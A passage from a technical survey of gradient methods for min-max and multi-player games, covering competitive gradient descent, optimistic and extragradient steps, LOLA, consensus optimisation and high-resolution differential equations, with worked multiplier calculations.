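With exact gradients, optimism also works in some games that are not convex-concave. *Linear Last-Iterate Convergence Rates for Optimistic Learning in Harmonic Games* (Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which any number of players choose probabilities over finitely many actions. Such a game is harmonic if the players' actions can be given positive weights so that, for every combination of actions, the weighted changes in loss from all one-player deviations add up to zero. In matching pennies, for example, the amount one player would gain by switching always equals the amount the other would lose by switching. A two-player zero-sum game is harmonic if it has an equilibrium in which every action has positive probability, but harmonic games need not be zero-sum.

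Under a suitable measure, continuous-time players in a harmonic game keep a constant distance from certain equilibria, as they do when circling the origin on f = xy. Ordinary discrete steps increase this distance and proximal steps reduce it. The paper shows that optimistic and extragradient steps stay close enough to proximal steps to reduce it too.

The result covers rules that keep a running total of each player's gradients and convert the total into probabilities, including the multiplicative version of OGDA. With a small enough constant η, the distance measure after t steps is at most a constant times exp(−cη²t). The result requires exact gradients and a regularity condition near the equilibria. This condition always holds if the game consists of pairwise interactions.

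The constant c depends on the game and the starting point, so this does not contradict the arbitrarily slow examples. The permitted step size is very small, at most 1/880 even when all the other constants in the bound equal 1. For games made of pairwise interactions, Lazarsfeld and colleagues prove that the same rules without optimism move away from such equilibria at a geometric rate, as GDA does on f = xy. This continues until they approach the boundary, where some probabilities are zero.

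## Competitive gradient descent, which solves a small game at each step

Competitive gradient descent (CGD) needs no previous step, whereas OGDA predicts the next gradient by assuming that the last change will repeat. In CGD, the two players solve a simplified version of the game at the current point, with each taking the other's coming move into account, and then play that solution. Schäfer and Anandkumar, who proposed the method in 2019, object that most earlier corrections to GDA have no clear game-theoretic motivation and add ad hoc terms and parameters.

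### A local model that contains interaction

For a single player, each step of gradient descent minimises a local model of f. A small move p changes f by about pᵀ∇f. This linear model has no minimum, so a quadratic penalty keeps the move short:

```
minimise   pᵀ∇f + ‖p‖²/(2η)        which gives   p = −η∇f
```

*Implicit competitive regularization in GANs* (2019) interprets the linear term as the player's belief about f and the penalty as the player's uncertainty about that belief.

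Now let x move by p and y by q. The linear model becomes pᵀ∇_x f + qᵀ∇_y f. The best p does not depend on q, nor the best q on p, so both players ignore each other and the result is GDA. Schäfer and Anandkumar therefore add the lowest-order term that contains interaction:

```
m(p, q)  =  pᵀ∇_x f + qᵀ∇_y f + pᵀ(D_xy f) q

x minimises  m + ‖p‖²/(2η)          y maximises  m − ‖q‖²/(2η)
```

This model is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each player's move when the other's is fixed. Setting the two derivatives to zero gives

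```
p  =  −η (∇_x f + (D_xy f) q)
q  =   η (∇_y f + (D_yx f) p)
```

Each player takes a gradient step, but with the gradient that the model predicts after the opponent's move. If d = (p, q), the two equations together say d + ηAd = −ηv, so the update is

```
new z  =  z − η (I + ηA)⁻¹ v
```

The inverse of I + ηA always exists in a min-max game. For any vector d, Ad is perpendicular to d, so (I + ηA)d is at least as long as d and is zero only when d is. The players also gain nothing by randomizing their moves, which only raises the expected penalty. The local game therefore has exactly one equilibrium.

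Substituting the second equation into the first gives the x-player's move on its own:

```
p  =  −η (I + η² D_xy f D_yx f)⁻¹ (∇_x f + η (D_xy f) ∇_y f)
```

The last bracket is the SGA direction with γ = η. The inverse then divides the step by 1 + η²σ² in a direction with interaction strength σ, so the step shrinks more where the interaction is stronger.

### Implicit in the interaction, explicit in the curvature

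Let z now be the displacement from a resting point, so that v is approximately Sz + Az. The CGD update can then be rearranged to

```
new z  =  z − η (S z + A (new z))
```

CGD treats the pure second derivatives explicitly, at the old point, as GDA does, and the mixed ones implicitly, at the point where the step ends, as the proximal point method does. On a bilinear game the pure second derivatives are zero, so CGD and the proximal point method are identical. *Convergence of Gradient Methods on Bilinear Zero-Sum Games* (2019) derives the same matrix inverse for the proximal step, so CGD also converges on these games at every step size.

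An implicit step alone does not guarantee convergence. *Implicit Midpoint Gradient Descent* (2026) proposes a rule for bilinear games that uses the gradient halfway between the old and new points. Like CGD, it is stable at every step size, but the players stay at a constant distance from the equilibrium, and only the average of their positions over time approaches it. CGD moves towards the equilibrium because it uses the interaction at the end of the step.

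For the example f = (a/2)x² + cxy − (a/2)y², both CGD multipliers have size

```
|1 − ηa| / √(1 + η²c²)
```

The numerator is the multiplier of gradient descent without any interaction, and the denominator comes from the proximal step. Stronger interaction only makes the multipliers smaller. If a is positive, the step limits of the two rules differ by a single sign:

```
GDA:    η < 2a / (a² + c²)
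CGD:    η < 2a / (a² − c²)   if |c| < a,   and no limit otherwise
```

At η = 1/a the numerator is zero, so CGD reaches the solution in one step. This happens because the penalty ‖p‖²/(2η) equals the true curvature term (a/2)p² at that step size, so the local game is the original game. Vater and colleagues show one-step convergence for a = c = 1, where GDA with the same step size cycles forever, and attribute it to the special structure of the game.

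The same coincidence occurs in the earlier game with separate losses, f = x² + 3xy and g = y² + 3xy, where CGD with η = 1/2 reaches the Nash equilibrium from (ε, −ε) in one step. Plain gradient steps and SGA both diverge from that point. At η = 1/3, however, CGD's matrix has no inverse, and below 1/3 CGD diverges from the same point too. CGD's stability is not assured in games without the min-max structure.

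### Levels of anticipation

The inverse can be expanded as a series:

```
(I + ηA)⁻¹ v  =  v − ηAv + η²A²v − η³A³v + …
```

Schäfer and Anandkumar interpret the partial sums as levels of reasoning about the opponent. With one term, each player assumes the other will not change strategy, which gives GDA. With two, each player responds to the other's GDA step. Each further term adds another level of anticipating the other player's reasoning, and the full sum gives the equilibrium, where both players' expectations are correct.

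On f = xy with η = 0.5 and a start at (1, 0), the best replies are p = −0.5q and q = 0.5(1 + p). Starting from the assumption that nobody moves, they give:

| Terms kept | Move expected from the opponent | Moves (p, q) | New point | Distance from the origin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | (0, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) | 1.118 |
| 2 | the one-term move | (−0.25, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.5) | 0.901 |
| 3 | the two-term move | (−0.25, 0.375) | (0.75, 0.375) | 0.839 |
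| 4 | the three-term move | (−0.1875, 0.375) | (0.8125, 0.375) | 0.895 |
| All | the actual move | (−0.2, 0.4) | (0.8, 0.4) | 0.894 |

The series converges only if ησ is below 1 for the largest singular value σ of D_xy f. On f = 3xy with the same η, the moves eventually grow with each round of reasoning: (0, 1.5), (−2.25, 1.5), (−2.25, −1.875), (2.81, −1.875) and so on. The local game still has an equilibrium at about (−0.69, 0.46), and that move takes the players to 0.55 times their original distance from the origin. CGD solves for the equilibrium directly, so it does not need the series to converge.

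Linearized CGD (LCGD) keeps two terms, giving the direction v − ηAv, which is SGA with γ = η. On f = αxy, it converges only if ηα is below 1.

### Anticipating the opponent and shaping the opponent

Schäfer and Anandkumar equate LCGD with an older method, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), and the higher terms of the series with higher-order LOLA. The first claim is correct for min-max games, but neither holds in general.

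In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2017), each player improves its own result as it will be after the opponent's next gradient step. Let the losses be f and g, so that the y-player's gradient step is q = −η∇_y g. The x-player's gradient then has two possible corrections:

```
anticipation:   (D_xy f) q           =  −η (D_xy f) ∇_y g
shaping:        (∂q/∂x)ᵀ ∇_y f       =  −η (D_xy g) ∇_y f
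```

With anticipation, a player responds to the opponent's step as given; with shaping, the player also tries to change that step, which is possible because the opponent's gradient depends on x. LCGD uses only the anticipation term, while the original LOLA rule uses only the shaping term. In a min-max game, g = −f, so both terms equal η(D_xy f)∇_y f, and the two rules are the same if LOLA uses the same step size throughout.

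Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) corrected the general claim in *COLA*. They define LOLA with both terms, which would double the correction in a min-max game, and prove that LCGD equals LookAhead, a method that Zhang and Lesser published in 2010. The CGD series gives higher orders of LookAhead. Higher-order LOLA is also harder to compute because it needs third derivatives, whereas CGD reuses the same mixed second derivatives.

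Their counterexample has losses f = (x + y)² − 2x and g = (x + y)² − 2y. Every point with x + y = 1 is a resting point. The anticipation term is zero there because ∇_y g is zero. But ∇_y f is 2, so the shaping term pushes the x-player away. CGD cannot leave a resting point this way, because its direction is always a matrix times v, which is zero there.

Shaping can still lead to better outcomes when the players could cooperate. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the LOLA paper reports that LOLA players with exact gradients learned tit-for-tat, which rewards cooperation and punishes defection, 81% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary gradient learners. Willi and colleagues found that CGD ends in mutual defection. In a min-max game, the players can't benefit from cooperating because one player's gain is always the other's loss.

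### The case against the pure second derivatives

A full second-order model would also include the pure second derivatives. The direction would then be

```
(I + ηJ)⁻¹ v        instead of        (I + ηA)⁻¹ v
```

This is the proximal point step with v replaced by its linear approximation. Near a resting point, an eigenvalue λ of J gives the multiplier 1/(1 + ηλ). If λ has a positive real part, this multiplier has magnitude below 1 at every step size. CGD lacks this guarantee. If the players do not interact, CGD is the same as GDA and diverges once ηa exceeds 2. Leaving out the pure terms is therefore a disadvantage in convex-concave games, and Schäfer and Anandkumar's four reasons for doing so mostly concern other games.

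One reason to leave out the pure second-derivative terms is that the linear system is easier to solve without them. The eigenvalues of I + η²D_xy f D_yx f lie between 1 and 1 + η²σ², where σ is the largest singular value of D_xy f. The condition number, the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the smallest, is therefore at most 1 + η²σ², and it largely determines how hard the system is to solve. (The published bound omits the 1, which cannot be right when the interaction is weak.) With the pure terms, the system may have no solution. For f = −(3/2)x² + 2xy − ½y² and η = 1, the matrix I + ηJ has rows (−2, 2) and (−2, 2), so it has no inverse.

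Including them can also produce what Schäfer and Anandkumar call irrational updates. If f curves downwards for the x-player more strongly than the penalty curves upwards, the point where the model's derivative is zero is the x-player's worst move in the model. For a single player with f = −5x² at x = 1 and η = 0.5, the full model's update moves x to −0.25 and raises f from −5 to about −0.3, although the player wants to minimize f. A plain gradient step moves x to 6, which lowers f.

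Both problems occur only when η times the size of a negative curvature is at least 1. They cannot occur in a convex-concave game, or under the step size limit in CGD's own convergence theorem. They are good reasons to prefer CGD when the user does not know the curvature in advance, as is usual with neural networks.

Pure second derivatives may also be a poor guide to the function beyond the immediate neighbourhood. Schäfer and Anandkumar give the example of x² + ε^(3/2) sin(x/ε) for a small ε. With ε = 0.0001, the sine term changes the function by at most a millionth and its slope by at most 0.01, but it changes the second derivative, which would otherwise be 2, by as much as 100 in either direction. They argue that the mixed derivatives are safer in GANs. If f is a smooth function of a generator's output G(x) and a discriminator's output D(y), then D_xy f contains only first derivatives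 of the two networks, whereas D_xx f contains second derivatives of G.

This argument holds for the generator but only partly for the discriminator. In a GAN, the discriminator takes the generator's samples as input, so D_xy f includes the discriminator's derivative taken once with respect to its input and once with respect to its weights. This second derivative can be just as erratic if the discriminator is not smooth.

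The remaining reason for using the bilinear model is that it is unaffected by linear changes of coordinates within each player's own variables. For a single player, a full second-order model has the advantage that it does not depend on the choice of linear coordinates. In a game, Schäfer and Anandkumar want this only for changes within each player's variables, because a change that mixes x and y could hand one player's variables to the other, which would make it a different game. However, a model that adds the pure terms also has this property, and they recommend a model that is quadratic in each player's move as the basis for a future second-order method.

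A stronger version of the argument uses curved changes of variables. Suppose x = φ(u) and both variables are single numbers. Then

```
∂²f/∂u∂y  =  φ′ ∂²f/∂x∂y
∂²f/∂u²   =  (φ′)² ∂²f/∂x²  +  φ″ ∂f/∂x
```

When a player parametrises its choices differently, the mixed derivative is only rescaled, but the pure second derivative gains a term that depends on the parametrisation. Away from a resting point, this term can reverse the sign of the curvature. The weights of a neural network are a fairly arbitrary parametrisation, which supports leaving the pure terms out of a model for GANs. This only partly justifies CGD, because its penalty ‖p‖² also depends on the parametrisation.

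### Constraints and empty threats

The local game leaves out constraints on the players' variables. The simplest fix is to take a CGD step and then move each player back to the nearest allowed point. *Competitive Mirror Descent* (2020) shows that this fix makes players react to "empty threats", moves that the opponent is not allowed to make.

For example, let f = x + 0.2y + xy, with x at least 0 and y between 0 and 2. The x-player should stay at 0, and the y-player should then choose y = 2. But in CGD's local game at x = 0, the x-player moves to a negative value, where raising y would lower f. The y-player therefore reduces y, while the constraint holds x at 0. With η = 0.5, y falls until both players are stuck at (0, 0), the y-player's worst choice. GDA would raise y by 0.1 per step until it reached 2.

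According to *Competitive Mirror Descent*, the same problem affects projected versions of other methods that use mixed second derivatives. It does not arise in GANs whose weights are unconstrained.

### The convergence theorem

Schäfer and Anandkumar prove convergence for min-max games in which the second derivatives of f change at a bounded rate. They also assume that η times the largest magnitude of either player's pure second derivatives is at most 1/18. The theorem has no such limit on the mixed derivatives.

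The proof bounds the change in ‖v‖² over one step. Positive curvature makes ‖v‖² smaller and negative curvature makes it larger, and the bound gives negative curvature three times the weight. Interaction of strength σ adds a reduction of at least

```
(1/3) · η²σ² / (1 + η²σ²)
```

as a fraction of the squared gradient in that direction. On a bilinear game the true reduction is three times as large. Further terms account for changes in the second derivatives during the step.

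CGD converges exponentially fast to a resting point if the net reduction is at least a fixed positive fraction at every point. If the corresponding condition holds at one resting point, it converges exponentially fast from nearby starting points. Schäfer and Anandkumar expect similar results for games with separate losses that are mainly competitive, but do not prove them.

The limit of 1/18 is strict, since gradient descent on a single quadratic function allows η times the curvature to be anything up to 2. It still allows large steps when interaction is the main difficulty. In the game with eigenvalues 0.1 ± 10i, CGD can use η = 0.5, far above GDA's limit, and each step then removes 81% of the distance to the solution.

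The theorem requires interaction in every direction that lacks positive curvature. If x has more variables than y, some directions in x have no interaction at a given point, and f must curve upwards along them for the theorem to apply. Interaction can outweigh negative curvature, so the theorem guarantees convergence to a resting point, but that point may not be a local Nash equilibrium.

### Computing the step

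Instead of inverting the matrix, a program solves this linear system for p:

```
(I + η² D_xy f D_yx f) p  =  −η (∇_x f + η (D_xy f) ∇_y f)
```

The matrix is symmetric and all its eigenvalues are at least 1, so Schäfer and Anandkumar use the conjugate gradient method. It improves an estimate of p step by step and needs only products of the matrix with vectors. Each iteration takes two mixed Hessian-vector products, one with D_yx f and one with D_xy f. In their experiments, the solver stops at a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

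The y-player's move does not require a second system. Once p is known, one more product gives its best reply:

```
q  =  η (∇_y f + (D_yx f) p)
```

The solver can also start from the previous step's solution, which is often close to the new one. When the interaction is weak, the matrix is nearly the identity and a few iterations are enough, so CGD needs little more computation than LCGD. Strong interaction requires more iterations. For separate losses, the matrix need not be symmetric, and Schäfer and Anandkumar recommend solvers for general matrices, such as GMRES.

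*Implicit competitive regularization in GANs* adds step sizes that adapt to each weight, as Adam's do. Let E_x and E_y be diagonal matrices that contain the players' current step sizes. The penalties become ½pᵀE_x⁻¹p and ½qᵀE_y⁻¹q, and the rest of the derivation stays the same. To keep the system symmetric, the algorithm writes p = E_x^(1/2)u and solves

```
(I + E_x^(1/2) D_xy f E_y D_yx f E_x^(1/2)) u  =  −E_x^(1/2) (∇_x f + D_xy f E_y ∇_y f)
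```

The paper calls this version adaptive CGD (ACGD). It sets each weight's step size from a running average of its squared gradients.

### When the steps shrink to zero

Vyas and Azizzadenesheli (2022), in *Competitive Gradient Optimization*, point out that CGD's correction disappears as η goes to zero, because (I + ηA)⁻¹v approaches v. With infinitely small steps, CGD follows the same path as GDA, so on f = xy it circles forever.

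*Last-Iterate Convergence of Saddle-Point Optimizers via High-Resolution Differential Equations* (2021) suggests one reply. It models several update rules with differential equations that keep the terms proportional to the step size. On bilinear games, the solutions of the equation for GDA diverge, while those for OGDA and extragradient converge. The usual limit of zero step size therefore drops the terms that distinguish these rules. Training uses finite steps, and with these CGD converges on f = xy.

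But the objection matters when the steps have to become small, for example to reduce the effect of noisy gradients. With steps of size 1/t, GDA on f = xy ended up circling the solution at 1.92 times its original distance. CGD divides the distance by the same factors that GDA multiplies it by, so it ends up circling at 0.52 times the original distance and never reaches the solution.

Competitive gradient optimization (CGO) keeps the correction by giving the interaction its own weight γ:

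```
new z  =  z − η (I + γA)⁻¹ v
```

Setting γ = 0 gives GDA, and γ = η gives CGD. The first two terms of the series are v − γAv, the SGA direction, so CGO is related to SGA as CGD is to LCGD. On f = αxy, each step multiplies the squared distance by

```
(1 + (γ − η)²α²) / (1 + γ²α²)
```

The players therefore converge whenever η is below 2γ, however strong the interaction is. On f = xy with η = 0.01, CGD takes about 14,000 steps to halve the distance to the solution, while CGO with γ = 1 takes about 139. With a fixed γ, CGO also converges when the steps shrink under the 1/t schedule. Vyas and Azizzadenesheli prove convergence with such shrinking steps for games in which the CGO direction always points away from the solution, so that subtracting it brings the players closer. These games include f = xy for every positive γ.

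The extra freedom weakens the justification for CGD. The interaction term in CGO's local game has weight γ/η, so with γ = 1 and η = 0.01 the players respond to an interaction 100 times as strong as the real one. The user also has to choose γ, and Schäfer and Anandkumar wanted to avoid additional parameters of this kind.

A large γ can also make CGO converge to bad points. In the family f = (k/2)(x² − y²) + xy, CGO with small steps converges to the origin whenever γ is above −k. Vyas and Azizzadenesheli count convergence at k = −2 as a success, because the origin solves the reversed problem, in which x maximises and y minimises. In the original game, the origin is the worst choice for both players. Their experiments cover only bilinear games and this family, and they leave GANs to future work.

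## The second-derivative terms side by side

Near any point of a min-max game, the four corrections all step along v plus some multiple of Av, Sv or both. Schäfer and Anandkumar compare the rules this way and find four ingredients: the plain gradient, a mixed term, a pure term, and a matrix inverse that only CGD uses. Each rule subtracts η times the direction listed here:

| Rule | Direction | The x-player's part |
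|---|---|---|
| GDA | v | ∇_x f |
| LCGD | v − ηAv | ∇_x f + η(D_xy f)∇_y f |
| SGA | v − γAv | ∇_x f + γ(D_xy f)∇_y f |
| Consensus | v − γAv + γSv | ∇_x f + γ(D_xy f)∇_y f + γ(D_xx f)∇_x f |
| OGDA | about v − ηAv − ηSv | about ∇_x f + η(D_xy f)∇_y f − η(D_xx f)∇_x f |
| CGD | (I + ηA)⁻¹v | (I + η² D_xy f D_yx f)⁻¹(∇_x f + η(D_xy f)∇_y f) |

All the corrections subtract a multiple of Av. Schäfer and Anandkumar interpret this mixed term either as each player anticipating the other's GDA step or as each player weakening the other's influence by making the other's gradient smaller. Foglia and colleagues also see the interaction between the players as the common basis of SGA and CGD.

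The rules agree on the sign of the mixed term partly because they were all designed to converge on bilinear games, where S is zero and only the mixed term is left. With the opposite sign, that term would make the players spiral outward faster than they do under GDA. The pure term, which bilinear games don't constrain, has a positive sign in consensus optimization and a negative sign in OGDA, and it is absent from the other rules.

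### What the sign of the pure term does

In the example f = (a/2)x² + cxy − (a/2)y², the real part of the eigenvalues measures how strongly each direction pulls the players inward:

```
GDA:          a
SGA:          a + γc²
consensus:    a + γc² + γa²
OGDA:         a + ηc² − ηa²     (approximately)
```

LCGD has the same real part as SGA with γ = η, and CGD divides that real part by 1 + η²c². The pure term contributes a², which is positive whether the curvature a is positive or negative. Consensus optimization therefore always adds an inward pull, and OGDA always adds an outward push. When a is positive, this pull or push mainly affects how fast the players converge.

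Where a player's loss has curvature a, the positive sign multiplies the player's step by 1 + γa, so its own gradient shrinks faster. The negative sign multiplies the step by about 1 − ηa, which Schäfer and Anandkumar compare to a damped Newton step. Newton's method divides the gradient by the curvature, so that a player takes shorter steps where its loss curves more sharply. The damped version for the x-player is

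```
p  =  −η (I + η D_xx f)⁻¹ ∇_x f  ≈  −η (∇_x f − η (D_xx f) ∇_x f)
```

The sign of the pure term determines whether a rule increases or reduces the unevenness of the curvature. Suppose the x-player's loss has curvature 1 in one direction and 4 in another, and both rules give the pure term a weight of 0.1. Consensus optimization then acts as if the curvatures were 1.1 and 5.6, which raises their ratio from 4 to 5.1. OGDA acts roughly as if they were 0.9 and 2.4, which lowers the ratio to 2.7.

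OGDA cannot take the larger steps that a more even ratio would normally allow. It diverges in the steeper direction unless η is below 1/6, and with η that small, more than 86% of the distance to the solution remains after each step in the flatter direction. With GDA at η = 0.4, only 60% remains in both directions.

The pure term matters even more in a rule that drops v and keeps only the correction. Lu (2020), in *An O(s^r)-Resolution ODE Framework for Understanding Discrete-Time Algorithms*, proposes such a rule, the Jacobian method, which replaces v with −Jv = −Sv − Av. On a bilinear game it moves straight to the solution. On f = x² − y², which GDA solves easily, it moves straight away from the solution, because v is no longer there to outweigh the negative pure term −Sv. Descent on L = ½‖v‖² uses Sv − Av instead and reaches the solution in both games.

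### A game with no interaction

Schäfer and Anandkumar isolate the pure term with f = α(x² − y²), using η = 0.2 and γ = 1. The players do not affect each other, so A is zero, and SGA, LCGD and CGD all reduce to GDA. Both eigenvalues of J are λ = 2α. The multipliers are 1 − ηλ for GDA and 1 − η(λ + γλ²) for consensus optimization. OGDA has two multipliers, and the larger one determines how fast it converges.

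| Rule | α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDA, SGA, LCGD, CGD | 0.6 | −0.2 | −1.4 |
| Consensus | −0.2 | −7.4 | −30.2 |
| OGDA (larger multiplier) | 0.74 | −2 | −4.35 |

At α = 1, every rule converges, with consensus optimization the fastest and OGDA the slowest. At α = 3, consensus optimization and OGDA diverge while the others converge, and at α = 6 all of them diverge. Schäfer and Anandkumar's runs show the same pattern. They conclude that the pure term doesn't systematically help with either sign, and recommend using only the mixed term.

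The test puts consensus optimization at a slight disadvantage, since γ = 1 gives its pure term five times the weight of OGDA's. In this game, consensus optimization is GDA with a step size of η(1 + γλ). This explains why it leads at α = 1, where the step size is 0.6 instead of 0.2, and diverges at α = 3, where it is 1.4. GDA could have matched the lead with a larger step size, and with η = 0.5 it reaches the solution in one step at α = 1.

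The pure term can still cause divergence when the weights are equal. With γ = η = 0.2, the multipliers of consensus optimization are 0.44 at α = 1 and −1.64 at α = 3, so it still diverges in the second case. GDA converges here when ηλ is below 2. The limit on ηλ falls to 1 for consensus optimization with γ = η, and to 2/3 for OGDA. The second-derivative term therefore reduces the range of safe step sizes with either sign.

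A true damped Newton step has a correction of the same sign as OGDA's, but no such limit on its stability. Its multiplier is 1/(1 + ηλ), or 0.71 at α = 1 and 0.45 at α = 3.

### Curvature and interaction together

Most games have both kinds of second derivative. A simple example is f = ½x² + xy − ½y², where S is the identity and J has eigenvalues 1 ± i. Let η = 0.4 and γ = 0.5.

OGDA needs the longest calculation. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, write q = ηλ. The next displacement is then (1 − 2q) times the current one plus q times the previous one. If each step multiplies the displacement by m, then m² = (1 − 2q)m + q, and for λ = 1 + i

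```
q    =  0.4 + 0.4i
m    =  ½ (1 − 2q ± √(1 + 4q²))
     =  ½ (0.2 − 0.8i ± √(1 + 1.28i))
     =  ½ (0.2 − 0.8i ± (1.146 + 0.559i))
     =  0.673 − 0.121i    or    −0.473 − 0.679i
|m|  =  0.68              or    0.83
```

The other eigenvalue, 1 − i, gives the same sizes. The remaining rules have one multiplier per eigenvalue, given by the formulas in their sections. The last two columns show each rule's best result when η is free and γ is fixed at 0.5.

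| Rule | Largest multiplier at η = 0.4 | Best η | Largest multiplier at the best η |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDA | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| LCGD | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.23 |
| SGA | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| Consensus | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| CGD | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0 |
| OGDA | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.71 |

Liang and Stokes use this type of game to show that interaction slows GDA at any step size. If σ is the smallest singular value of the interaction matrix, a GDA step leaves at least a fraction σ²/(1 + σ²) of the squared distance. Here σ = 1, so each step leaves at least half of the squared distance, or about 71% of the distance. LCGD, SGA, consensus optimization and CGD all leave a smaller fraction at η = 0.4.

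SGA and consensus optimization are equally fast at this step size, but for different reasons. SGA changes the eigenvalues to 1.5 ± 0.5i, which halves the rotation. Consensus optimization changes them to 2 ± i, because its pure term adds a stronger pull toward the solution. Consensus optimization is therefore faster for smaller η, and SGA is faster for larger η. With γ = 1, SGA removes the rotation entirely and reaches the solution in one step at η = 0.5. CGD is therefore not the only rule that can achieve zero, and both results depend on the two players having the same curvature.

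OGDA is slower than GDA at η = 0.4 because it reuses an old gradient, not because of its pure term. Reusing the gradient gives OGDA an extra multiplier of size 0.83. Its smaller multiplier, 0.68, is below GDA's 0.72. The extragradient method steps along exactly v − ηJv in this game without using earlier steps, and its multipliers have size 0.61, also below GDA's, although each step takes two gradients.

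With smaller steps this extra multiplier no longer matters. At η = 0.1, OGDA's largest multiplier is 0.904 and GDA's is 0.906. They are close because a = c here, which makes the mixed and pure terms cancel in OGDA's inward pull, a + ηc² − ηa². When each rule uses its best step, its largest multiplier is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

### When the steps become very small

The table of directions gives exact entries for GDA, LCGD, SGA, consensus optimization and CGD. The OGDA entry is an approximation that leaves out terms of order η² and, as the last calculation showed, does not describe the extra multiplier.

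The corrections in OGDA and LCGD are weighted by η, so they vanish as η shrinks, as CGD's does. In SGA and consensus optimization, the weight is γ, so the correction does not shrink with η when γ is fixed.

The game f = ½x² + xy − ½y², with η = 0.01 and γ = 0.5, illustrates this. Over 100 steps, the distance to the solution falls to about 37% of its starting value under GDA and OGDA, 36% under CGD, 22% under SGA, and 13% under consensus optimization. CGD would also reach 37% with η ten times smaller and ten times as many steps. All the rules converge here because f is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y.

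*Two-timescale Extragradient for Finding Local Minimax Points (2023)* notes that GDA and extragradient have the same limit as the step size goes to zero, even though extragradient converges on convex-concave games where GDA does not. Researchers often study update rules through this limit because differential equations are easier to analyse, but the limit hides such differences.

### Differential equations that keep the difference

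Lu's remedy is to look for a differential equation that matches an actual step more closely. Suppose z moves with velocity −v + ηu, where u is still unknown. As z moves, v changes too, and after a time η the position is

```
z − ηv + η²u + ½η²Jv      (plus terms of order η³)
```

A GDA step ends at z − ηv, so u must be −½Jv. An extragradient step ends at about z − ηv + η²Jv, which gives u = +½Jv. The same calculation for CGD, whose step ends at about z − ηv + η²Av, gives u = ½(Av − Sv). Without the minus sign in front, the velocities are:

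| Rule | Direction of the matching flow |
|---|---|
| GDA | v + (η/2)Av + (η/2)Sv |
| LCGD and CGD | v − (η/2)Av + (η/2)Sv |
| Extragradient and proximal point | v − (η/2)Av − (η/2)Sv |

Taking finite steps gives GDA hidden second-derivative terms. *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games* (Rosca, Wu and colleagues, 2021) derives these terms for general two-player games. In a min-max game, the pure term makes each player reduce its own gradient, as in consensus optimization. The mixed term makes each player increase the other's gradient, which causes the outward spiral.

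The mixed correction needs a weight of η/2 to cancel this hidden term, and only the weight above that pulls the players inward. For the Dirac-GAN, Rosca and colleagues find that the flow converges when the penalty on the other player's gradient exceeds this level, which in SGA means γ > η/2. LCGD and CGD use a weight of η, which leaves η/2 after the cancellation. To this order, their flow is the same as that of consensus optimization with γ = η/2, even though neither LCGD nor CGD contains a pure term.

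Rosca and colleagues' equations also explain why taking turns helps. If x moves first and the step sizes are equal, x's hidden mixed term has the harmful sign, but y's has the helpful one. On f = xy the velocities of x and y become

```
x:   −y + (η/2) x
y:    x − (η/2) y
```

The outward push on x and the inward pull on y balance, and x² + y² − ηxy stays constant. The actual steps of alternating GDA follow the same ellipse.

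Lu uses the new equations to ask when ½‖v‖² falls steadily. For the x-player under GDA, the following matrix has to be positive definite, with a matching condition for y:

```
D_xx f  +  (η/2)(D_xx f)²  −  (η/2) D_xy f D_yx f
```

Under extragradient and the proximal point method, the last two terms have the opposite signs. Interaction therefore hinders convergence under GDA and helps it under the other two methods, while the squared curvature has the opposite effect. When curvature is strong and the steps are small, D_xx f outweighs the last two terms, so all three methods behave alike. On a bilinear game, D_xx f is zero, so the terms of order η determine whether the players converge.

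Lu's method requires an update rule that leaves the iterate unchanged when η is zero. Wang and Luo (2026) explain in *A unified high-resolution ODE framework for first-order methods* that most methods with momentum fail this condition because the previous step still moves the iterate. Wang and Luo satisfy the condition by treating the velocity as a separate variable, and they apply this approach to momentum methods for minimisation.

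OGDA also depends on the previous point. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Saddle-Point Optimizers via High-Resolution Differential Equations* handles it with an equation that includes acceleration:

```
velocity + (η/2) acceleration  =  −v − ηJ (velocity)
```

For small η, the velocity is about −v and the acceleration about Jv. Substituting these gives a velocity of −v + (η/2)Jv, so OGDA has the same flow as extragradient to first order in η.

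For the game f = x² − y² with η = 0.2, the ordinary limit predicts that every rule multiplies the distance by 0.67 per step. Adding the terms of order η changes the prediction to 0.62 for GDA and 0.73 for OGDA, close to the true values of 0.60 and 0.74.

These equations are less reliable when steps are large. On bilinear games, the equations for OGDA and extragradient predict convergence for every η, but the methods converge only if η is small enough. Similarly, the equation for GDA on f = 6(x² − y²) with η = 0.2 predicts rapid convergence, but each GDA step overshoots the solution and ends 1.4 times as far away on the other side.

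## Step size and cost when the players interact strongly

Large steps make OGDA, SGA and consensus optimization diverge on bilinear games when the players interact strongly. CGD has no such limit on step size, but each step requires solving a linear system. Whether that is worth the extra computation depends on how much larger CGD's steps can be and how much the user knows about the game in advance.

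### Three strengths of interaction

Schäfer and Anandkumar tested the rules on f = αxy with α = 1, 3 and 6, always with η = 0.2 and γ = 1. The eigenvalues of J are ±iα, which gives these multiplier sizes (for OGDA, the larger of its two):

| Rule | α = 1 | α = 3 | α = 6 | Converges when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDA | 1.02 | 1.17 | 1.56 | never |
| SGA, consensus | 0.82 | 1.00 | 6.3 | α² < (2γ − η)/(ηγ²) |
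| OGDA | 0.98 | 1.06 | 2.3 | ηα < 1/√3 |
| LCGD | 0.98 | 0.88 | 1.28 | ηα < 1 |
| CGD | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.64 | always |

The published plots show the same pattern. At α = 1 every rule except GDA converges, and SGA and consensus optimization are the fastest because their correction has five times the weight of the others. At α = 3 OGDA diverges, while SGA and consensus optimization oscillate widely at a constant distance from the solution because their multipliers, −0.8 ± 0.6i, have a size of exactly 1. At α = 6 only CGD converges, and faster than at α = 1.

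### Where the limits come from

For SGA and LCGD the squared size of the multipliers is

```
SGA:     (1 − ηγα²)² + η²α²
LCGD:    (1 − η²α²)² + η²α²
```

Requiring each expression to be below 1 gives the limits in the table. For a fixed γ, SGA's condition is the same as η < 2γ/(1 + γ²α²). The right side is largest at γ = 1/α, where it equals 1/α. So when ηα is above 1, no choice of γ satisfies SGA's condition.

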